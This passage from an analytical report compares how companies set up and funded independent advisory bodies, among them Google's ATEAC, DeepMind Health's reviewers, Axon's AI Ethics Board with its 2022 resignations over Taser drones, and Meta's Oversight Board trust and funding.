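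Google's freedom to close the council best explains how a dispute about one member ended the work of all eight. The announcement did not commit Google to keeping ATEAC for any minimum period, and closing it was the quickest way to stop the argument. The writer Adam Greenfield criticised Google for shutting the council down rather than working through the consequences of inviting James. If Google had signed contracts with the members for the whole of 2019, closing the council would have cost it something. But contracts would not have stopped members from leaving, as most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022.

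### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind had already tried a more generous arrangement. In February 2016 it founded DeepMind Health, which made software for British hospitals. The unit's main product, an app called Streams, warned doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. Streams needed patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and many people worried about a company linked to Google handling them. DeepMind Health therefore set up a panel of nine Independent Reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

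| | ATEAC | DeepMind Health's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Google chose the members on criteria it had not published | Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, chose the first members personally |
| Term | The rest of 2019 | One year at first |
| Money | Google announced no budget | The panel controlled £50,000 a year |
| Information | Google planned to show members a draft policy | Members had broad access and signed no secrecy agreement |
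| Publication | Google planned to publish a summary | The panel published its own annual reports |
| Output | None | Reports in 2017 and 2018 |

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had its own secretariat, elected its chair and could speak to the press whenever it wished. Its only obligation was to produce an annual report. Suleyman wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing to do without the usual secrecy agreements. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

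The panel used its budget to hire outside specialists without asking DeepMind's permission. Security testers found some minor weaknesses in the software. Ergonomics consultants made a long list of recommendations for the app, and the panel noted that clinicians couldn't use the screens while wearing surgical gloves. The panel went over budget in its first year, spending £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to cover the excess. That was helpful, but a panel is less independent than its budget suggests if it has to ask the company for more money in the middle of an investigation.

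The panel's second report set its earlier concerns beside DeepMind Health's responses, so readers can trace some of the panel's influence. The company dealt with the security weaknesses. After the panel recommended publishing future contracts with hospitals, the company put two new ones on its website. The panel had also criticised the lack of work with the public, and a year later it found that this area had changed most.

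In July 2017, a day before DeepMind's health reviewers published their first report, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test Streams. A lawyer hired by the reviewers had concluded that DeepMind only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which left the hospital with the main legal responsibility. The campaign group medConfidential compared the report to a child's alibi, "It wasn't me! Ask my mum".

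The accusation of leniency about legal roles is weak, because the Information Commissioner reached the same conclusion as the panel's lawyer. medConfidential had a better argument about testing. The reviewers had written that there must be some way to test software without compromising confidential records, and medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and DeepMind hadn't used them.

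### Changes to the reviewers' terms

The reviewers were unpaid, as a sign of their independence, but after a year they decided this couldn't last because it was hard on members whose employers wouldn't donate their time. They considered four options: a fee from DeepMind, a fee from an outside foundation, a payment to charity for each member's work, or no change. They thought foundation money would make them more independent, but that people might ask why a foundation should save DeepMind the expense. They preferred a fee from DeepMind, combined with fixed terms and a more independent way of appointing members.

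They got the fee and only part of the rest. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the new terms were:

- Each reviewer would receive £6,157 a year.
- Appointments would last one year, with a suggested total of up to three years that DeepMind could potentially extend.
- The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision.
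- Apart from the annual report, the panel would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything it planned to publish.

The fee put little pressure on the reviewers. If a harsh report raised a reviewer's chance of losing the post by 50 percentage points, and the reviewer hoped to serve two more years, the expected loss would be 0.5 × £6,157 × 2, or £6,157. The short terms were a bigger problem, because a DeepMind executive made the final decision on who joined the panel. The notice period let DeepMind prepare a reply but gave it no right to remove anything from the report.

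### The panel's warning about Alphabet

In their second report, published in June 2018, the reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. Many of the unit's ethical commitments went further than the law required, so no regulator would enforce them. The reviewers urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways to make its promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

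DeepMind Health welcomed the scrutiny, writing that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better" (King, 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). Five months later, on 13 November, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, which could bring the app to many more patients.

Research Professional News reported that the move also ended the review panel. *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a press report republished by BIIA, quoted the explanation that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity. DeepMind had named three new reviewers only that summer.

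There is no evidence that Google wanted to silence the panel, and the reorganisation is enough to explain the closure. But the reviewers' budget and freedom to publish came from an agreement with one unit, which its owner could reorganise. The agreement would have protected the panel only if it had also bound Alphabet, or had required whoever took over the unit to keep the panel.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for autonomy

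DeepMind's founders had worried about Google's control from the beginning. According to 9to5Google's summary of a 2019 investigation by *1843* magazine, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology. If DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, an ethics board would control it.

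On paper this was a far greater power than ATEAC or the health reviewers had. But the companies never disclosed who sat on the board, and its members were rumoured to include all three of DeepMind's founders. If so, the board could have protected DeepMind from Google but would have been a poor check on DeepMind itself. Outsiders couldn't judge its independence without knowing who was on it or what it had decided.

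*The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its main AI research team to form Google DeepMind.

### Outside advice on Google's models in 2026

Google now uses outsiders mainly to test its models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an internal forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models. An AGI Futures Council advises on long-term risks, but its members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. Gemini 3 was Google's leading model at the end of 2025. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to the model and obtained assessments of it from companies and research groups including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

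These testers have some freedom. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Google DeepMind pays them for their time, lets them choose their methods and doesn't log their work with the model. But the testers then hand over their analyses and raw data, and Google's experts rate how serious the problems are and write the reports. If a tester finds that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, Google decides whether that counts as a severe risk.

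Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When it assesses misuse risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concluded that the April update improved the policy overall but called its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

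In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial that gives outsiders more control over how its models are tested. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons are testing a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential questions. Cryptography hides the questions from Google, so the company can't use them to prepare later models for the test. This makes a good score more believable, but the trial covers one of Google's smaller models, and keeping the questions secret doesn't oblige Google to act on a bad result.

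## Axon's AI Ethics Board and the resignations of 2022

Axon's AI Ethics Board advised the company for four years and changed some of its decisions, whereas Google closed its advisory council before it gave any advice. Axon's board ended after most of its members resigned together in June 2022.

### How the board worked

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up its AI Ethics Board to advise on AI products for the police. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says its purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

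The board had eleven members in 2019, with backgrounds in AI, law, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon picked the first members, who suggested later members for the existing board to ratify. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. A coalition of civil rights groups wrote to the new board, arguing that an ethics process could be legitimate only if it centred on people from heavily policed communities.

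Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all. Some turned the money down or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, which planned the meetings and helped write the reports. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

The board's members reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused their requests for information. In return, they had to keep products secret until Axon made them public, and if Axon dropped a product, they could never discuss it. Axon also adopted operating principles, in which it promised to let the board discuss any new police technology that carried substantial ethical risks before launching it. Employees who thought Axon was breaking the principles could complain to a company official or a board member, but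 the principles set no penalty for violations.

### Advice that Axon took

In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with people of colour, women and young people, and a mistake could lead the police to treat an innocent person as a suspect. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database.

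Axon agreed. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said it would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", Complex reported. The board had also left the question open, planning to return to it if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups.

This was the board's best-known success, but Axon gave up little by following the advice in 2019. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. Body cameras also lacked the battery life to scan faces throughout an officer's shift.

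The *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) lists other successes. Axon had withdrawn a software tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation on licence plate readers and created a group to hear from community leaders. The members also wrote that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice. They had little reason to flatter Axon by then, though they may have wanted to show that their four years had been worthwhile.

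### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. The board considered only the use that members found most persuasive, against an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who have to stay further back may use a gun instead.

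The board designed a small pilot with strict conditions. A human would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was within the rules. Local lawmakers would have to authorise the drones, and the public could see video of each incident.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this pilot. The four supporters pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year. They thought the safeguards were strong enough to justify a trial in a few cities. The eight opponents agreed that the drones might save lives but doubted that the police would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, and many officers fired for misconduct find work at another agency. Axon had agreed to let the board publish a full report on its decision,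 and the members were just starting to write it.

### Axon's announcement of 2 June

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would present Taser drones as an answer to school shootings. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged Axon to hold back.

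Smith announced the plan on 2 June. Axon wanted to install armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras that would stream live video. The board had warned Axon against constant surveillance for years and had never evaluated the use of armed drones in schools. Axon mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words into its press release.

The board responded with a unanimous statement, which Axon posted on Twitter, calling the company's decision "deeply regrettable". The members who had voted for the pilot therefore also objected to the school plan, or at least to how Axon had announced it.

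Smith denied that he had ignored the board. In the Associated Press reports in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he said people could disagree and that the dispute proved "our board is not a whitewash". He had gone public quickly because he thought people would forget the pain of Uvalde within six months and focus on what could go wrong with the drones. He also stressed that Axon had not launched a product.

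That gave Axon a possible defence, since it had promised to consult the board before launching a product. But it had also promised to let the board discuss risky technologies that Axon was only considering. Two days' notice of a public announcement hardly met that promise, and Friedman and colleagues called the announcement a breach.

### Nine resignations and a pause

On 6 June nine members published a joint resignation, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They included Friedman, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, and Miles Brundage, who was head of policy research at OpenAI.

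Axon paused the project at almost the same time. WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* dates the pause to Sunday 5 June, the day before the letter became public, while the Associated Press dates it to Monday 6 June. Either way, Smith probably knew about the resignations, because his statement called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw before Axon could address their technical questions.

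Accounts also differ on how many members the board had. Friedman and colleagues put the number at 12, which fits the 8 to 4 vote. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives 13. WIRED's count of four members who did not sign the letter, added to the nine who did, also makes 13, but WIRED names only three of the four. The resigning members' figure of 12 is probably right.

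If so, at least one of the nine had voted for the pilot, because only eight had voted against it. That supports what the members said about their reasons. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon sometimes took the board's advice and sometimes didn't, and that what mattered was whether Axon discussed the issue properly first.

The three non-signers whom WIRED named had all led police forces: Carmen Best in Seattle, Charlie Beck in Los Angeles and Warren Stanley at the California Highway Patrol. Smith said that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal, which may explain why they didn't resign. Their advisory roles ended soon afterwards, when the board disbanded.

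### Should the board have had a veto?

Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer scientist who resigned, told WIRED that companies should have to drop a product if their ethics board opposes it. Smith had already argued against this in a Reddit question-and-answer session. He said he had chosen people sceptical of the police because Axon makes tools for the police. If the board could control the company, he said, he would have to add members with the opposite outlook, and Axon would lose the criticism it had set the board up to provide.

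Smith had a point, because a company will choose its advisors more cautiously if they can block its products. Replacing three of the eight opponents with supporters would have given the drone pilot a 7 to 5 majority. But his argument doesn't explain why Axon gave the board two days' notice. Axon could have waited for the board's report and then rejected it, without giving up any control over its products.

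### Axon's new council and the drone plan

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, although Axon called it independent. The Markup could not find any public reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website. The old board's reports had disappeared from the site, but the Policing Project kept copies online.

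Axon has since published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council sees a limited number of early-stage products each year. If Axon chooses which ones, it can keep its most controversial ideas away from the council. Axon did not directly answer The Markup's question about whether the council was advising on armed drones.

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In January 2023, when the former board members published their report on Project ION, Axon was promoting armed drones at its own conference. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones and ground robots can distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. A foundation that owned Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, and Axon argued against the proposal.

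Axon had not sold a Taser drone by September 2023. A spokesperson told The Markup that interest was highest in areas of public safety where the drones could save the lives of officers and the public. This sounds closer to the use the board had studied than to drones in school ceilings. The resignations may therefore have helped end the school plan, but they didn't persuade Axon to give up on armed drones.

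### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers wore them, and the software looked for roughly 7,000 people on police watch lists. The officers did not see any matches during the trial, because other staff reviewed them later at the station.

Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside review. He did not object to a pilot in itself but wanted Axon to publish its evaluations of the technology. Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, an argument similar to his defense of the drone announcement. He said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, and that testing it outside the United States would help Axon work out what safeguards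 it needed.

Axon had only promised not to sell face matching "at this time", so the trial did not clearly break that promise. But the trial did not meet the board's conditions. The board had wanted the technology to work equally well for all groups before anyone deployed it on body cameras, and Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

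The board had also wanted an open, democratic decision before police anywhere adopted face recognition. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025 without objecting. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, she said the police needed her approval first, while they argued that they only had to submit the assessment.

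A technical fault also stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January 2026. In April, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the software's supplier, which Axon had declined to name. The chair of the police commission said then that he expected a report from the police before they took any further action. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called the trial probably the riskiest police surveillance programme of its kind that she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

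### What resigning achieved

The resignations seem to have worked better in the short term than the board's public dissent. The unanimous statement of 2 June did not stop Axon, but the company paused the project within four days, once most of the board was leaving. Axon was also under pressure from others, so the timing doesn't show how much of the pause was due to the resignations. EFF, a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, had urged its supporters to question Smith on Reddit (EFF, 2022).

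The resignations probably had more effect because so many members left together. Axon could have replaced one unhappy member, but it could hardly claim to have an independent ethics board after three-quarters of the members had left. Resigning also cost the members fairly little, since most had other jobs and gave up at most $15,000 a year. Advisors who live on a lab's fees would find it harder to leave together.

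The members could explain their objections in detail because Axon had already agreed to a public report on the board's decision and had disclosed the drones in patent filings and its own announcement. Their non-disclosure agreements still covered anything Axon had not made public about future products. If they had resigned over a product that Axon had never disclosed, they could not have told anyone what it was. A company can therefore make a resignation much less effective by keeping its plans secret.

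Advisors can threaten to resign repeatedly, but resigning ends their role. The critics who left Axon's board lost access to the company's staff and plans, whereas a judge who dissents stays on the court for the next case. The board had intended to judge for itself whether face recognition had improved enough to reconsider. By 2025 the board no longer existed, and Friedman had to ask for Axon's test results through the press.

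Staying might not have prevented the Edmonton trial, since Axon was free to reject the board's advice, and it would have let Axon keep using the members' names after breaking its promise to consult them. But if the board had survived and Axon had then kept its promise, the members could have questioned Axon's engineers and raised objections before any officer wore the cameras.

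## Meta's Oversight Board: its legal structure, record and funding

Axon had only promised to consult its ethics board, and when it broke the promise, the members could do little except resign. Meta gave its Oversight Board firmer protection. It put the board's money in a trust and cannot take it back, and it agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts.

The board reviews Meta's decisions on whether to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and civil society figures among its members, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can ask the board to take their case, and Meta can refer cases too. The board deals with online speech, not AI safety, but it has the same basic problem as a lab's advisors because the company it judges supplies its money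 and much of its information.

### The trust and the company it owns

Meta created the structure in October 2019, when its name was still Facebook. There are four parts:

- Meta is the settlor, the party that creates and funds the trust.
- The Oversight Board Trust holds the money. Its trustees are a bank's trust company and a small group of individuals, six of them in August 2023.
- Oversight Board LLC is a company that belongs entirely to the trust. It signs contracts with the board's members, pays them and employs their staff.
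- The Oversight Board, which can have between 11 and 40 members, decides the cases.

The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) contains the full trust agreement as it stood that August. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has given to the trustees. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, and Meta would help choose them.

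Meta can't abolish the Oversight Board as easily as Google closed ATEAC. Changing the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board.

However, the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement, so they cannot make the board more independent without it. They also need Meta's consent to form a new company, to move the money to another trust, or to invest it in anything except one fund of safe, short-term US government debt. The trust also has no say in who runs Meta, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

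### Choosing and removing members

According to the Oversight Board's charter (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the rest of the first members.

The board now finds its own new members. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025, a committee of members interviews candidates and the whole board votes on them. The names then go to the "individual managers" of Oversight Board LLC, who have 30 days to appoint or reject each one. Meta can suggest candidates, as can any member of the public.

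Members serve three-year terms and can stay for nine years in all. Renewal is close to automatic under the bylaws, because the managers approve anyone who has fulfilled their contract and wants to continue. As with Virginia's judges, this may remove much of the pressure that renewable terms normally create.

Board members can be removed only for breaching the board's code of conduct, and the bylaws rule out removing anyone because of a decision about content. Two-thirds of the other members can vote to remove a colleague, but the managers must approve and the individual trustees must consent. The managers can also remove a member without a board vote, again with the trustees' consent.

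That consent is a weaker check than it looks, because the individual managers and the individual trustees are the same people. The code of conduct also gives them some discretion, because it tells members to avoid "even the appearance of impropriety" in both their personal and professional lives. Managers who wanted to remove a troublesome member could look for a breach of that rule, although they would have to persuade themselves, and perhaps the press, that the member's opinions were not a reason for the removal.

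### Meta's power over the trustees

Meta can't dismiss a board member, but it has more control over the trustees who appoint the members. It chooses the trustees. Under section 6.2.3 of the trust agreement, once a trustee has served for two years, Meta has six months to direct the trustee to resign, "with or without cause". If it doesn't, the trustee begins a three-year term, and Meta has the same option at the end of that term and each later one. Trustees can serve any number of terms.

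Under the agreement, each individual trustee receives $200,000 a year and the chair receives $220,000, before adjusting for inflation. Suppose a trustee hopes to serve one more three-year term, and siding with the board in a dispute makes Meta 50 percentage points more likely to end the trustee's service. By the earlier formula for the cost of candour, p × F × N, the trustee's expected loss is 0.5 × $200,000 × 3, or $300,000.

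The calculation probably overstates the pressure on some trustees. Those serving in 2023 included Catherine O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a law professor at Yale. Both had other ways to earn a living and reputations to protect. But Meta could replace them with people who needed the money more.

Meta can also remove a trustee mid-term if anyone has filed a formal complaint with the police, in any country, accusing the trustee of certain kinds of misconduct. The agreement does not require a charge or conviction.

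The company agreement of Oversight Board LLC (2023) forbids the trustees, as individual managers, to interfere in the choice of cases or in decisions about them. A trustee who wanted to please Meta could still approve a smaller budget or reject an outspoken candidate for the board. Meta therefore has no direct control over who sits on the board, but it has some indirect control because it can end the trustees' appointments.

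### Information, secrecy and dissent

For each case, Meta must give the board the post, its history and the reasons for the company's decision. The board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides that the board doesn't reasonably need the information, that providing it isn't technically feasible, or that there are legal, privacy or safety concerns. Because Meta makes that judgment itself, it can withhold embarrassing material without openly breaking the rules.

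Meta has much less control over what the board publishes. In cases that involve private information, Meta gets about three days to check that the decision doesn't expose anyone's personal details. It isn't allowed to make any other substantive change, and the board publishes the decision on its own website.

A panel of five members normally hears each case. Staff assign them at random as far as availability allows, with at least one member from the region concerned. The panel's draft decision then goes to the whole board, which can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. If panel members disagree, the decision includes the dissenting views without naming the dissenters. The board also doesn't reveal who was on the panel, citing the members' safety.

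This makes it hard to punish a member for a particular opinion, as secret votes do at the EU Court of Justice. But because members commit to making only joint statements about decisions, a dissenter can't publicly explain an objection or build a reputation for standing up to Meta. Readers also can't check whether a particular member always sides with the company.

### Binding rulings on posts, optional advice on rules

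An Oversight Board ruling that Meta must restore or remove a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law, and Meta has seven days to comply. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the board found that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up, so Meta had to remove it. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether acting on them is feasible.

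The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or to how it enforces them. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may refuse. The board can therefore bind Meta on single posts but not on the rules that apply to billions of users. Some Meta services, including WhatsApp and Messenger, are largely outside the board's authority.

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), users and Meta submitted 558,235 appeals in 2024, and the board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Meta referred only eight of the cases, so the board would still have plenty of work if Meta stopped referring any.

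The board usually rules against Meta. It overturned the company in 14 of its 20 decisions in 2021 and in about 90% of its decisions in 2023. These rates are a poor measure of how often Meta makes mistakes, because the board picks cases that raise difficult questions. They are also weak evidence of independence. In 31 of the 65 decisions in 2024, the board used a shorter procedure for posts on which Meta had already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. Overturning Meta in these cases does not require disagreeing with the company, although publishing the mistake may still help other users.

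### What "about 75% implemented" means

Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reported that the company had answered 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta has implemented about 75% of the board's recommendations. That is close to a figure in the board's annual report, which said that 74% of its 317 recommendations were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". This standard is much looser than implementation alone, as the board's own count from August 2025 shows.

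| Status of the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta has carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta has partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 |
| Meta left the recommendation out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

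Outsiders can confirm that Meta has fully carried out only the recommendations in the first row, about 19% of the 317. Adding the partly completed ones brings the share to about 34%. The board reaches roughly three-quarters only by including the next two rows, which rely on Meta's account of its own work. The board notes that large changes take time, so some of the 89 recommendations in progress will no doubt move to the first row.

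Meta keeps a separate tally in an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025. The appendix lists 89 recommendations. Meta marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and has no further updates on the other two. The appendix covers only part of the 326 recommendations, so these numbers don't give an overall completion rate.

Some of the completed recommendations made a visible difference. At the board's urging, Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered content in 2024, and Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items over 29 days that October. Meta also ended its near-total ban on using "shaheed", an Arabic word that roughly means martyr, for people it had designated as dangerous. Meta had removed more content because of this word than any other. The board's own analysts found that widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5% after the change.

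These effects are larger than those of any other company board in the earlier sections. But a count gives a small correction to a notice the same weight as a change to the hate speech rules, and it leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for advice.

### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 7 January 2021, the day after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, Facebook suspended his accounts indefinitely. Two weeks later it referred the decision to the Oversight Board, which published its first rulings that month.

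The board asked Facebook 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven and parts of two others, including questions about how the design of its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

On 5 May 2021 the board upheld Trump's suspension but objected to making it indefinite. Facebook's rules contained no such penalty, and the board accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague punishment and then asking the board to approve it. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years, starting from that January, and published new rules on penalties for public figures during unrest. It let Trump return in early 2023.

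A minority of the board wanted to go further, for instance by making suspended users acknowledge their wrongdoing before they could come back. The decision describes this view without naming the members who held it.

The case is mixed evidence of the board's independence. In its first months, the board publicly rebuked Facebook over the most prominent account it could have reviewed, and Facebook changed the penalty within a month. But the ruling also let Facebook keep Trump off its platforms for the time being, which was what the company most wanted, and left it to decide for how long. An order to restore the accounts at once would have been a better test.

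### The end of US fact-checking

Four years later, Meta made a much bigger decision without asking the board. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated the accuracy of posts. It would replace the programme with Community Notes, which lets users add context to one another's posts.

Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill and describe women as household objects. Meta would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations and use its automated systems to look for content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

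Meta did not refer these changes to the board beforehand, and the charter did not require it to. The charter lets Meta request an advisory opinion on its policies, but the board can issue one on its own initiative only as part of a decision on a case. The board therefore had to wait for suitable cases before it could address the changes.

In April 2025, more than three months after the new rules took effect, the board used a group of rulings to criticise Meta for announcing the overhaul hastily and without saying whether it had studied the effects on human rights. The board made 17 recommendations, some on enforcing the rules against bullying and harassment.

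Later that year Meta did ask for an opinion, about extending Community Notes to other countries. According to Turner, it asked the board which factors to consider in the rollout and how to weigh them. The question is useful, but it assumes that Meta will expand the programme. Meta can also withdraw a question. According to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022), in May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the board called "disappointing".

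In 2021 Facebook had a reason to share responsibility for a decision that was bound to anger many people. In 2025 it seems to have already made up its mind, and advice could only have delayed it. A board can have members with secure positions and full freedom to publish and still be left out of the most important decisions if the company chooses when to consult it. Unlike Axon, Meta broke no promise, because it had never promised to consult the board on policy changes.

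### Funding from 2019 to 2028

An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. Under Section 1.2 of the trust agreement, nobody has to contribute more, apart from narrow exceptions such as some insurance costs in the trust's first months. The trustee, a bank, can recommend a further contribution, but Meta is free to refuse.

| Announced | Meta's contribution | What it was meant to cover |
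|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | The board's start-up and first years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years, according to Axios |
| 2024 | $30 million | Operations through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Operations through 2028 |

The Oversight Board confirmed in 2022 that the first two sums were separate, totaling $280 million. MediaPost describes the 2024 contribution as at least $30 million a year for three years, but the chair of the trust wrote in the board's annual report of a single contribution of $30 million. The figure for 2026 comes from Reuters, as cited by MediaPost. Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced the 2026 funding in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* without giving an amount.

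In the bylaws, Meta also promised to fund the trust upfront for at least six years. That period, counted from the trust's creation, ended in October 2025. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. Platformer's sources also said that staff expected another round of layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The board had about 80 staff in 2022.

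The 2022 commitment works out at $50 million a year, whereas the 2026 sum of $13 million extended the board's funding by one year. The trust may have had savings left, so these figures don't measure the board's budget directly, but they suggest Meta expects a much smaller organisation.

Meta was moving safety work from people to automated systems and cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure, and nothing in Platformer's account suggests that it was punishing the board for its opinions. A company under that pressure might cut even a body it thought highly of. Cost-cutting could still affect the board's independence much as punishment would, because members who know that the next contribution is in doubt have a reason to avoid annoying Meta.

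Meta could have avoided this with an endowment, and the board would never have had to ask for more money. Going by the board's account of the 2024 contribution, Meta has given $323 million in total. If Meta had given all of that in 2019 and the trust had spent 4% a year, a rate many foundations consider sustainable, the board would have about $13 million a year indefinitely, the same amount as the 2026 contribution. That would have paid for far fewer than 80 staff. The trust would also have needed Meta's permission to invest in shares, because government debt alone might not keep up with inflation.

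### Co-chairs who also manage the budget

Since 2025, the board's co-chairs, who help choose and decide cases, have also served as managers of Oversight Board LLC. As managers, they draw up the budget and long-term strategy with the individual trustees. The chair of the trust described the change as a way to bring strategy, budget and operations together.

The change has some merit, because members now have a voice in a budget that Meta's appointees used to control. But it also weakens the kind of separation that commercial research ethics boards keep between sales staff and reviewers, because the co-chairs now have to think about money as well as cases. When Carozza announced the funding in May 2026, he also praised "Meta's leadership" for supporting outside scrutiny, which is an ordinary courtesy to a donor but not one that judges usually have to extend to a party in their cases.

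### Criticism of Meta in 2026

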